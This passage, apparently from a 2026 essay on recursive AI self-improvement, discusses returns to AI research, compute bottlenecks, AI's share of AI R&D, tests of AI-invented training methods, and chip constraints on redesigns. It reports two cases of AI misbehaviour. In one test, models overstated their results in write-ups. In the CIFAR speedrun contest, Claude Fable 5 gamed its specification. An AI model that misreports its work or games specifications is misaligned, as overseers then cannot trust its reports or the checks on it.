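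The margin is thin, and the 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend below 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume it makes progress at most twice as fast. If λ were 1 and the other number stayed the same, r would be 0.99 and progress would not speed up. A likely reason for the high λ is that computing also grew quickly during the period, so the estimate includes gains that came from extra chips rather than from researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but they also give reasons why r could be higher, such as improvements made after the main training run, which most estimates leave out.

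The formula can't hold for long in any case. Continued without end, it gives infinitely many doublings in less than 19 months.

Other shortages could appear before that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing for running AI researchers, and computing for training as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes more efficient software, which lets a company run more copies of an AI, from more capable software, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If research needs every kind of task, millions of extra copies help little while AI still can't do some of them. The paper's model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over them.

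### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

AI already does a considerable part of the work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, compared with 1% in March. The company based this estimate on ratings by its own models, so the rapid growth is more informative than the exact share.

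Progress also seems to have sped up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 models will complete tasks that take an expert several months. The speed-up began before AI did much of the research, so other causes, such as larger training runs, probably explain at least part of it.

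When AI has to invent a new method, the results are much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. That would be a serious fault in a self-improving system, which might adopt a worse design because it misjudged its own results.

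MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a similar test by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave AI agents six days, a computing budget and the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working and showed little imagination in responding to flaws in their research designs.

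Models do better when somebody has defined exactly what to improve. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5 beat the existing record, but it was prone to specification gaming, or satisfying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Whitfill and Wu mention an earlier example, in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

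These results suggest that AI can already speed up the tuning of an existing design, and that this will bring many modest gains. They give less reason to expect the sudden discovery of a radically better one. But the tests of invention cover only three research problems, and AI has found new ideas in mathematics that people had missed for decades. Unlike a proof, though, a new training method can't be checked without training a model, so even a very inventive system would have to wait for its experiments to finish.

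### How specialised chips affect a redesign

The chips that run a finished model fastest are often the hardest to use for a different one. Taalas's HC1 is the extreme case because its model is built into the silicon, so a new base model needs a new chip. An AI running on such chips could think very quickly but could do little to improve itself on them.

Wafer-scale chips are programmable, so a new design can run on them if it fits. Memory is the main obstacle. If an AI found a better version of Kimi K2.6 with twice as many weights, they would take up a terabyte. An Nvidia rack with 13.4 TB could load them right away, but Cerebras's 20 wafers have only 880 GB between them, so the AI would have to take over more wafers and run fewer copies. Similarly, if a redesign of K3 doubled the cache for each token, the 59-wafer system could serve 95 long requests at once instead of 190.

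New operations can also be slow, because a wafer's cores read distant memory much more slowly than their own. A design that often needs data from all over the network would lose much of the wafer's advantage until engineers, or the AI, found a better way to arrange it.

Graphics chips are more flexible, but they too are best suited to the kind of network that developers use today. Cannell points out that a radically better design would have to be better on hardware that companies have increasingly optimised for the current one. This is a particular problem for Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, because if its wiring were as sparse as the cortex's, most of the multiplications on a graphics chip would be by zero. Cerebras's cores can skip zeros, so such a network might run better on wafers.

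Another kind of redesign would favour wafers even more. Developers train models on huge batches of text, which keep hundreds of thousands of chips busy at once. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* considers what would happen if a better method had to process examples one after another. Most of a large data centre would sit idle, because adding chips to the training run would only slow it down. Training speed would depend on how quickly one machine could complete a single step. If a wafer did this 50 times as fast as a graphics chip, a training run that took half a year on wafers would take 25 years on graphics chips.

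The essay puts the chance of such a shift at under 25%, and the wafer's memory would limit which models could benefit. One wafer can hold only 2.2 billion weights along with the extra numbers that training needs. That is enough to store what Landauer estimated an adult remembers, but a trillion-weight model would have to pass every training example through hundreds of wafers.
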